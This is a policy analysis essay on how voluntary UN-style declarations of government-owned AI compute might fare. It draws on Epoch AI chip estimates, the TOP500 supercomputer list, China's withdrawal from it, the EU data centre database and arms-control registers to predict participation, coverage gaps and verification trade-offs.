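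Epoch's estimates still have several known errors. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, so weeks or months may pass before the chips run in a data centre. Epoch also leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. It can only list the owners of a significant minority of the world's compute as "Other", a category that probably includes most state-owned chips outside China.

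American export controls have made legal Chinese purchases of AI chips easier to count. Nvidia and AMD designed chips such as the H20 and MI308X to comply with the controls, and Epoch assumes that nearly all of them went to Chinese buyers. Sales of these chips will become a less useful indicator as China turns to its own suppliers. Huawei, which is not listed on a stock exchange, publishes far less about its sales than Nvidia does.

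Satellite images and information about power supply help estimate the computing capacity of individual sites. Epoch estimated the number of some of xAI's chips from the capacity of the company's data centres instead of from sales figures. It also publishes the locations of many large AI data centres, but these sites hold only a minority of the global stock of AI chips. Satellite images, like the aerial images from Open Skies flights, cannot show which chips are inside a building.

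These methods can show how fast the world's stock is growing and which companies own most of it, but they are poor at measuring what a particular government owns. An error of 1 per cent in a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, more than four times the capacity of the US government's fastest listed supercomputer. Companies also have shareholders who expect detailed accounts, while a defence ministry can buy through contractors and classify the contract.

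### Government machines on the TOP500 list

Many governments already publish details of some of their computers, mainly through the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers that academics began in 1993 and update every June and November. Operators who choose to take part run a standard test called Linpack and submit the result. In the test, the machine solves a large set of equations with high-precision numbers. The list gives each machine's location, processor type, speed and often its power use.

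Seven of the ten fastest machines in TOP500's June *Highlights* (2026) belong to governments or public research centres. Those seven provide 44 per cent of the combined speed of all 500 listed machines. The second fastest, El Capitan, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where the US government uses it to maintain its nuclear weapons. American officials evidently think they can publish the size, location and power use of a nuclear weapons computer without revealing what it calculates.

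European governments are also open about their shared machines. All the working supercomputers of EuroHPC, a joint programme of the European Union and participating states, appeared on the June 2026 TOP500 list, including new ones in Greece and Sweden, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Japan lists ABCI 3.0, a machine for AI research at a national institute. These governments benefit from publicity because they want researchers to use the machines and voters to see what their money bought, incentives that a defence ministry with a private cluster lacks.

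The TOP500 list does not include the number of chips in each machine, but readers can often calculate it from the number of cores, or small processing units. El Capitan has 11,340,000 cores, and TOP500 counts 252 per chip, so it has exactly 45,000 chips. The table uses the same method for four state machines. The conversion counts each chip in the American, German and Swiss machines as one H100, because their specifications indicate that they match it at 8-bit calculations. The Chinese figure is based on the total 8-bit speed that Dongarra reports.

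| Machine | Country | Linpack speed (exaflop/s) | Main chips | H100-equivalents | Power during the test (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 45,360 | about 20,000 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 45,000 | about 45,000 | 29.7 |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 23,536 | about 23,500 | 15.8 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 0.435 | 10,400 | about 10,400 | 7.1 |

China's LineShine is about a fifth faster than the United States' El Capitan on the Linpack benchmark but has less than half as many H100-equivalents. On a lower-precision test, which resembles AI work more closely, El Capitan was also about twice as fast. Each country could therefore correctly claim the lead by choosing a different unit.

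LineShine also shows that estimating compute from electricity use can produce large errors. The other three machines provide about 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Applying that ratio to LineShine's 42 megawatts would give 63,000, three times the correct figure. A declaration limited to specialised AI chips could also omit LineShine, because it runs on general-purpose processors with built-in circuits for AI.

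Most cloud companies do not submit their AI machines to the list, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Reuters cites a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues that found xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. The list is therefore a poor guide to the world's AI compute, but a fairly good guide to public research machines outside China.

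### China's retreat from the list

China once had the most machines on the TOP500 list, with 228, or 45.6 per cent of the total, in November 2019 (TOP500, 2019). China's National University of Defense Technology had developed one of them, then the fourth fastest in the world. Any military connection evidently did not prevent China from disclosing the machine.

In mid-2022 China still had the most machines on the list, with 173 to the United States' 126, but it was leaving out its best ones. Dongarra, who helped found the TOP500 and introduced the Linpack test, said the organisers had received no results for two new Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3. He knew they existed because scientists had published papers about work done on them, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*. In the Register's terms this was selective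 reporting, and a count of entries would not have revealed it.

The count then fell steadily:

| List | Chinese machines | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 228 | 46% |
| June 2022 | 173 | 35% |
| November 2023 | 104 | 21% |
| June 2024 | 80 | 16% |
| November 2024 | 63 | 13% |
| June 2025 | 46 | 9% |
| June 2026 | 30 | 6% |

The June 2024 list contained no new Chinese machine, according to TOP500's *Frontier keeps top spot, Aurora officially becomes second exascale machine*. TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot, Frontier and Aurora follow behind* reported none in November 2024 either, and added that China no longer seemed to take part as much as before. TOP500 reported the same for June 2025. The speed needed to make the list rises every year, so older Chinese machines dropped off without their operators having to withdraw them, and no new ones replaced them. The number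 of Chinese machines on the list therefore kept falling for years after China had stopped submitting its best ones.

Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 list. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017, which can't be right for the country as a whole, since China had 228 machines on the list in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* says China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, while Reuters says it stopped submitting in 2023. The last two dates are compatible if China first withheld its leading machines and let other operators continue submitting for about two more years.

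The Chinese government has not publicly explained the change, so the evidence about its motives is indirect. A Chinese scientist involved in the project told the South China Morning Post that research institutions had "indefinitely halted" their submissions because of trade friction with the United States. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, was less sure that there was a central order, since some Chinese universities were still sending in data. Ling, in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, reports that Dongarra speculated that Washington might restrict technology exports further if China had the world's fastest computer.

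Fear of sanctions fits the timing. According to Tom's Hardware, the change came after the United States had put the manufacturer Sugon and the centre that runs one of China's best-known supercomputers on a trade blacklist. It also fits what insideHPC found at home, where China's exascale machines were missing from a Chinese computing society's list of the country's 100 fastest. China could have included them there if it had objected only to a foreign-run ranking. This doesn't prove that a TOP500 entry ever caused a sanction, but officials had good reason to avoid the risk.

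Other countries did not retaliate. The United States had 126 machines on the list in mid-2022 and 173 in June 2025. American laboratories lost little by continuing, because they had disclosed the same kind of information for decades and no one was using it to cut off their supply of chips.

In June 2026 LineShine, a new entry, gave China first place on the TOP500 list for the first time since 2017 (TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026)). One analyst told Reuters that China's decision to submit the machine surprised him more than its speed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California suggested that Beijing wanted to convince the world that export controls were useless. LineShine suited that purpose because its processor was designed in China.

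Even then, the disclosure was incomplete. Dongarra's 14-page report on LineShine covers its processors, memory, network and planned storage, but lists the processor's manufacturer and production process as "not stated". An American official checking for export control violations would most want those two details. They are also missing from the usual sales data, since Epoch tracks only one Chinese chipmaker, Huawei.

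LineShine remained first in November, but TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other big system, so China has not resumed regular reporting. The November list had only 27 new machines from all countries, the fewest ever. Operators may be replacing their supercomputers less often or submitting fewer of them. Either way, the list now contains less information about recent purchases.

### The EU's mandatory database

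A 2023 European Union directive on energy efficiency requires data centre operators to disclose how much energy and water they use, how much of the energy is renewable and whether they reuse waste heat. It applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred H100s. Operators do not have to disclose how many AI chips they have, although a site's energy use gives a rough upper limit on the number.

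About 770 data centres reported, or 36 per cent of those that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, which summarises a European Commission study from June 2025. Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* says that only about a third of operators have submitted complete data. The reporting rate is slightly below the Register's participation rate for 2024, even though the Register is voluntary.

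The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the scheme was new and companies had to collect figures that many of them had never needed before. The 36 per cent figure is also approximate, because the Commission had to estimate the number of eligible data centres, at just over 2,000, whereas the number of UN members is known. A compute regime that relied on lists of sites would have the EU's problem, since nobody could calculate how complete the lists were without knowing how many sites existed.

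The public sees less than the Commission does, because the European Commission regulation that set up the database allows its figures to be published only in aggregate. The directive separately requires member states to make data centres publish certain information themselves, according to a draft regulation from the European Commission (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) reports that on 2 July 2026 the Commission published a revised draft that would give data centres a mandatory sustainability rating and an electronic label. These would make individual sites easier to compare on energy and sustainability, but not on computing power.

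The directive also exempts data centres that serve defence or civil protection. A government can therefore require hundreds of private companies to report their electricity use without reporting on its own military data centres. EU members, most of them military allies, accepted this exemption even in a law about energy efficiency.

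## What the record predicts for voluntary declarations of state AI compute

Suppose the UN General Assembly invited all 193 members to declare each year the AI chips and data centres that their governments own, control or fund for their own use. The request would have no more legal force than the Register's. The arms regimes are a fairly good guide to which governments would respond and what they would leave out, but a poor guide to exact numbers, because compute differs from weapons in who owns it and how quickly it goes out of date. Three or four rounds of reports would be enough to test most of the predictions.

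### Many reports from states with little to declare

In the early rounds, most reports would probably come from governments with few AI chips or none. Nil returns made up 59 per cent of submissions to the Register from 2000 to 2003, when participation was near its peak. A handful of countries hold most of the world's AI compute, so most governments could likewise report zero or a small amount.

Governments will send nil returns only if doing so takes very little work and they have some reason to do it. Compute only partly meets the first condition. A defence ministry knows whether it has tanks, but AI chips may be in universities, weather services and hospitals that buy their own equipment, and many governments have no office that counts them. A reporting threshold of, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents would help, because few public bodies in a small country could exceed it without the finance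 ministry knowing.

Compute does worse on the second condition. Small states drifted away from the Register because reporting brought them little. The biological weapons returns have a similar problem. According to Puscas, UN disarmament researchers think a lack of trained staff holds those returns back, but a lack of willingness is the bigger and more persistent obstacle. Compute declarations would therefore most likely have a few good rounds and then slowly lose small states. Some may stay longer if taking part brings them training or a say in wider talks on AI, which several delegates asked for at a workshop Puscas reports on.

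The prediction would be wrong if fewer than a third of the reports in the first three rounds were nil returns or totals below the threshold.

### Absence or late exit of the largest holders

The governments with the most compute would probably stay away, or take part for some years and then leave. Several of the largest military powers have done the same with the Register and the UN's military spending report.

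Large holders do not declare when they would lose more by declaring than they would gain from reading other declarations. The United States and China both seem to meet that condition, for different reasons. American agencies can already estimate much of the world's stock from chip sales and satellite images, so other governments' reports would add little. An accurate total from China would help Washington judge how well its export controls work. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. Nobody outside China knows how many of those chips the state holds, if any. But a full declaration by chip model could confirm purchases that American law forbids, so Beijing would have to omit the chips or admit to having them.

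Another reason applies to whichever country is ahead. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that rivals gain from warning each other about large AI projects only if neither expects a small lead to last. A government that believed its lead could become permanent would have no incentive to let anyone monitor its projects.

Washington and Beijing may be only partly absent, listing a few famous computers but no national total. El Capitan and LineShine show that both governments will disclose a machine that makes them look strong.

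The prediction of absence would be refuted if both governments declared national totals for three years in a row and included their defence and intelligence agencies. Ruling out a late exit would take much longer, since Russia left Open Skies almost twenty years after the treaty entered into force.

### A hypothetical register with 68 reports

By October 2025, 68 of the UN's 193 members (35 per cent) had reported to the Register for 2024. A compute register could receive the same number of reports without any from the two largest holders, the United States and China.

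Epoch AI estimates from customs records that, since 2022, about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The other 18 per cent has gone to the rest of the world. No one knows how much of the world's AI compute governments own. If they owned 1 million H100-equivalents, divided in the same proportions, the US government would hold 720,000, China's government 100,000, and the other 191 governments a total of 180,000.

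If the 68 reporting states held an average share of that 180,000, they would declare:

180,000 × 68 ÷ 191 ≈ 64,000 H100-equivalents

The table compares this with other possible outcomes.

| Who reports | Participation rate | H100-equivalents declared | Share of all state compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 states with an average share | 35% | 64,000 | 6% |
| The same 68, leaving out a military half | 35% | 32,000 | 3% |
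| 68 states that hold everything outside the US and China | 35% | 180,000 | 18% |
| Every state except the US and China | 99% | 180,000 | 18% |
| 68 states with an average share, plus the US | 36% | 784,000 | 78% |

If 68 governments reported to a compute register, its participation rate would be 35 per cent, but it could cover as little as 3 per cent of state compute. Adding the United States would raise participation by half a percentage point and coverage by 72 points. If nil returns made up the same share of reports as in the Register's best years, only 28 of the 68 governments would declare any chips.

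If the two largest holders did not take part and the participating governments declared everything, coverage would probably fall between the table's figures of 6 and 18 per cent. Countries with large public supercomputers, such as Germany and Japan, have been willing to report to the Register, so the 68 would probably hold more than an average share.

The country shares are uncertain too. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on known chip clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three quarters and China 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other states. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in such data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little.

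A bigger problem is that these shares describe all AI compute, most of which belongs to American companies. Governments' own compute is probably spread more evenly. If the US government held only 40 per cent of state compute and China's government 20 per cent, declarations from 68 average states would cover 14 per cent of the total, and declarations from any group without the US and China would cover at most 40 per cent. Coverage would still be well below the participation rate unless the reporting states included most of the larger holders.

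Declarations could also cover a shrinking share of state AI compute even if the same states kept participating. The American share of new AI compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data (何, 2026). If the US government's own purchases rose with that share, a fixed group of other states would declare a smaller part of the total each year.

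### Civilian sites declared, military sites omitted

Governments would probably declare research supercomputers and leave out most military and intelligence machines. EU members exempted defence sites even from a law on energy efficiency, and parties to the Arms Trade Treaty may omit national security information from mandatory reports.

The UN Register of Conventional Arms is a weaker precedent for declaring state AI compute than it looks. Governments report to it even though almost everything on its list is military, but they mostly report sales, which at least one other government already knows about. Far fewer report the weapons they hold.

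Governments would have to see a danger in naming military sites and be able to distinguish those sites from civilian ones. The danger is plausible. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to harm a rival may take more interest in its data centres. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so a declaration would increase the risk most for smaller ones.

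Separating civilian from military compute is harder, since a university cluster can run an air force's simulations overnight. A list of civilian machines would therefore still reveal something about military capacity, and a register that exempted military sites would give governments a small reason to put their chips there. Scher and Thiergart advise against placing AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, because that would make later verification much more difficult.

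The prediction would fail if the defence ministries of, say, three of the ten biggest military spenders published chip counts for their own clusters.

### Home-built chips and rented capacity

A compute register modelled on the UN Register would miss chips that states make for their own use, but for now the gap would be fairly small. 何 notes that almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so even chips designed by American companies usually cross a border before anyone uses them, and an import declaration would cover them. The register would mainly miss Chinese chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The gap would widen if Chinese production grew or if packaging moved to the United States.

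Diplomats could avoid the problem by asking states to declare holdings instead of transfers, since a chip counts as a holding wherever it comes from. Whether compute meets the condition for this prediction therefore depends on how diplomats draft the declaration. The precedent is discouraging, because the Register's expert groups have always kept reporting of domestic production optional.

A form about holdings would still miss rented capacity if it covered only what governments own. Two approaches would make the owner report instead. Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* suggests a Global Compute Registry in which owners of large clusters, public or private, would report their location and capacity, who uses them and for what type of work. Belfield described American requirements in 2024 for companies to notify their government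 about large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025. Either approach would reveal much more rented capacity, but by regulating companies, which goes well beyond inviting governments to report.

If most governments with large totals also declared the capacity they rent and the chips they make at home, the prediction would be wrong.

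### One major exit prompting another

Withdrawals from Open Skies and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe prompted other states to leave, but China's retreat from the TOP500 and the American withdrawal from the Register did not.

The most likely explanation is that anyone can read the TOP500 and the Register, while the two treaties gave access only to members. One member's exit should therefore prompt others to leave mainly when members share data only among themselves.

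Whether compute declarations would meet that condition depends on their design. If China and the United States exchanged figures in private and one of them stopped, the other would have little reason to continue. If both published their totals and one stopped, the other might continue for its own reasons, such as prestige or pressure at home. The evidence for this is thin, because the United States left the Register only in January 2026 and the TOP500 has never involved a promise between governments.

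It would count against the prediction if one of the two countries left a private exchange and the other kept sending its figures for two more rounds. It would also count against it if one country's exit from a public register led the other to stop as well, because access to the data would then not be the explanation.

### Disputes over who may see the data

Members would probably argue from the start about who could see the declarations. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty and OSCE states have disagreed over the same question. Some treaty parties report privately, and some OSCE states withhold data from particular rivals.

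Such disputes arise when the information would be valuable to someone outside the agreed group, as information about compute would be. A list of chip models would help officials enforce export controls, and a list of sites would help military planners.

States might first argue about which organisation should hold the data. China and the United States disagree in their policy statements about the UN's role in setting and overseeing rules for AI, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Washington has just left the Register, which a UN office runs, so that office, the obvious host for a compute register, might be unacceptable to the United States, the largest holder of compute.

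This prediction would be wrong if governments agreed on a single public form and none asked for a private option in the first three rounds.

### A first step or false reassurance

Supporters argue that voluntary measures create habits. Puscas reports that long practice produces an expectation of compliance, and that governments that abruptly abandon a voluntary measure face stern political reactions. She calls self-reporting the cornerstone of multilateral talks on cybersecurity, where outsiders can hardly observe a state's capabilities. Delegates at her workshop thought confidence-building could start before anyone regulates AI. But none of the measures she suggests for AI involves declaring compute, so her argument supports voluntary measures in general and not compute declarations in particular.

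Others value declarations as a baseline for later checks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks:

1. keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules
2. bringing newly made chips under monitoring
3. finding existing chips that nobody is monitoring

They expect declarations at the start of an agreement to cover most existing chips, leaving inspectors and intelligence agencies to search for the rest. They also think finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to become unworkable if smaller facilities become capable of dangerous work. One version of Scher and Thiergart's scheme also starts from self-reports, but pairs them with physical inspections.

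Governments might report their compute more honestly in an early voluntary baseline than in a later compulsory one, because they have less reason to lie before any limits exist. But a government that expects limits could understate its compute from the first year, especially if it knows of Russia's complaint that other states used the Register's categories to define arms embargoes.

A baseline for compute would also go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth of about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a complete inventory would cover less than 3 per cent of the world's capacity three years later. It would still help investigators trace individual chips, but it would not show which state had the most compute.

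Critics object that nobody should rely on a statement they can't check. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that an agreement between rivals will succeed only if each can confirm that the other is keeping it. They point out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which shows whether the fuel is suitable for weapons, but a chip carries no physical trace of its past calculations. Even a verified count of chips would not show what they had been used for.

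The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, though it is discussing companies that develop AI, not governments. The biological weapons returns give the critics some evidence. Puscas describes returns that conflict with public information, and countries that may report no major change while their biotechnology industry advances rapidly. Officials also make honest mistakes because they lack time or their agencies fail to coordinate. Any of these problems can reduce trust in the whole process, so a careless declaration of compute might leave rivals more suspicious than no declaration would.

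The critics are mostly thinking of agreements to limit AI, where a false statement could hide a violation. A voluntary declaration limits nothing, so a false one would do less damage. It probably wouldn't mislead defence ministries, the audience that critics worry about most, because they seldom trust a rival's unverified figures, as Germany's response to the troop numbers for Zapad 2017 showed. Journalists, parliaments and small governments without their own intelligence agencies would be easier to mislead, especially if they saw a participation rate of 35 per cent and assumed it meant that a third of the world's state compute had been declared.

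The critics' alternative is far more demanding. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban developing superintelligent AI, on the belief that it would kill everyone. States would have 120 days to move every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites open to inspection. According to the annotations, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many university clusters.

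Less ambitious verification may already be feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that many possible agreements would not need speculative advances in technology, and that some could rely on existing hardware. But no major government has offered to admit inspectors to its data centres, so in the next few years states are more likely to be choosing between an unverified declaration and no declaration.

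### Why closer checking may not settle the argument

If unverified declarations are too weak, the natural remedy is to check them, but Daley warns that each gain in assurance about AI may expose sensitive information. He argues that AI worsens the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size before it begins. Monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how heavily they are used and what traffic crosses the network, to confirm that a run stayed below the limit. They could also learn from the same data how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work.

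Daley describes a loop that follows from this:

1. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict the data it provides.
2. The restrictions leave its rival unsure whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

Better AI makes the loop harder to escape because a system that detects more cheating can also infer more from harmless data. Governments must also consider what future systems could extract from data that a rival stores today.

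He illustrates the politics with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

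A single national total is relatively safe to publish. It reveals little, partly because the government decides what to include. But ten years of totals by chip model would show how fast a country can install hardware and when a supplier cut it off, and the government could not take back the figures it had already published.

Daley proposes that monitors collect information in a form that separates the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and concedes that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state. The loop is also a conjecture for AI, since no government has yet monitored another's data centres under an agreement. Arms control has sometimes overcome the difficulty, as with the missile sensor of 1987.

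A government can learn to publish its total AI compute without learning anything about admitting inspectors, which carries most of the risk. This weakens the case for declarations as a first step. In Europe, it took eleven years to get from voluntary exchanges to agreed inspections.

### Design changes with some evidence behind them

Reusing data that governments already collect has the best record, thanks to the checkbox that lets states submit their Arms Trade Treaty reports to the Register as well. For compute, governments could draw on the EU's data centre database, public supercomputer lists and customs records.

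Customs records show both the promise and the limits of reusing existing data. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The two governments had collected these figures for other purposes, and comparing them revealed a discrepancy that neither had announced. But customs data record the value of goods and rarely show whether a ministry is the final user. Governments might also refuse to forward their records once they see what such comparisons can reveal.

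Publishing independent estimates beside declarations has revealed gaps, such as the F-35s missing from an American report. For compute, outsiders know more about who owns chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but had identified the sites of only 15 per cent. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, with capacity equal to roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute.

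Estimates would be a reasonable check on large sites but a poor one on small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may fail below that. A ministry with 5,000 chips in an ordinary office building could probably leave them out of its declaration without being detected. There is no evidence that publishing estimates makes more governments report. A government might correct an estimate that made it look weak, or it might prefer to keep its rivals uncertain.

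The evidence is mixed on whether allowing private reports gets more states to report. China reports under the Arms Trade Treaty only in private, and most OSCE states exchange their military budgets in confidence, which suggests that privacy brings in some states that would refuse to publish. However, private reports became much more common in the treaty's first six years, while the overall reporting rate did not rise. The treaty's membership changed over those years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the private option mostly led states to report privately instead of publicly.

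*OHGOOD*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests an international register of AI chips and their owners that states could query or view. A government could, for example, check whether a particular chip was listed without seeing the other entries. No arms regime has tried this.

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty are good precedents for linking a compute declaration to a wider agreement, but the declaration would be safer with its own legal basis in case that agreement collapsed.

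There is currently no international agreement on compute to link a declaration to, and governments seem reluctant to create new bodies. Delegates surveyed by Puscas scored a new UN expert group on AI confidence-building at 2.5 out of 4 for political acceptability, compared with 3.7 for a public promise to write national AI strategies. She cautions that the survey is only illustrative, but it still supports adding a declaration to existing meetings.

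### Design changes that remain conjecture

Belfield proposes a stronger link, in which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. This would give most governments a strong reason to cooperate, but none of the arms regimes offered a comparable reward, so their record can't show how well it would work. The United States would have little incentive to comply because its companies design most of the chips, and China would have less as its own industry grows. If countries had to make a declaration to buy chips, it would also no longer be voluntary in practice.

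Rolling nil returns rest on a sound idea, since small states respond when reporting becomes easier. The Register already accepts them, but nobody has measured how many extra reports they produce. Their three-year period would be too long for compute. At the growth rate Emberson gives, world capacity would increase about 36-fold in that time, and a government with nothing to declare in the first year could own a large cluster by the third. It would be safer for a return to lapse after one year, or as soon as the government ordered chips above the threshold.

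The benefit would also be mostly cosmetic. If 40 more governments sent nil returns to the hypothetical register, its participation rate would rise from 35 to 56 per cent, but its coverage would stay at 6 per cent. Publishing estimated coverage next to the participation rate would at least let readers see that the extra returns had not increased coverage.

None of these regimes offers a successful precedent for rules on sharing data after a member leaves. When the United States left Open Skies, European members refused to give Russia written guarantees that they would not pass data to Washington. Governments might find such rules easier to agree on before anyone knows which member will leave first. The rules could end a departing state's access to new declarations and forbid the remaining members to pass them on, but no one could verify that its allies complied.

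A more reliable way to prevent leaks would be to give members less information. Under the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, the international agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. The secretariat of a compute register could similarly send members only national totals and keep chip models and locations to itself. Members would then have to trust the secretariat, and would lose the detail that makes a declaration easy to check.

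The location of a data centre would need more protection than a list of chips. The list loses most of its value within a few years because newer models replace the chips, but the location stays useful to an enemy for as long as the building stands.
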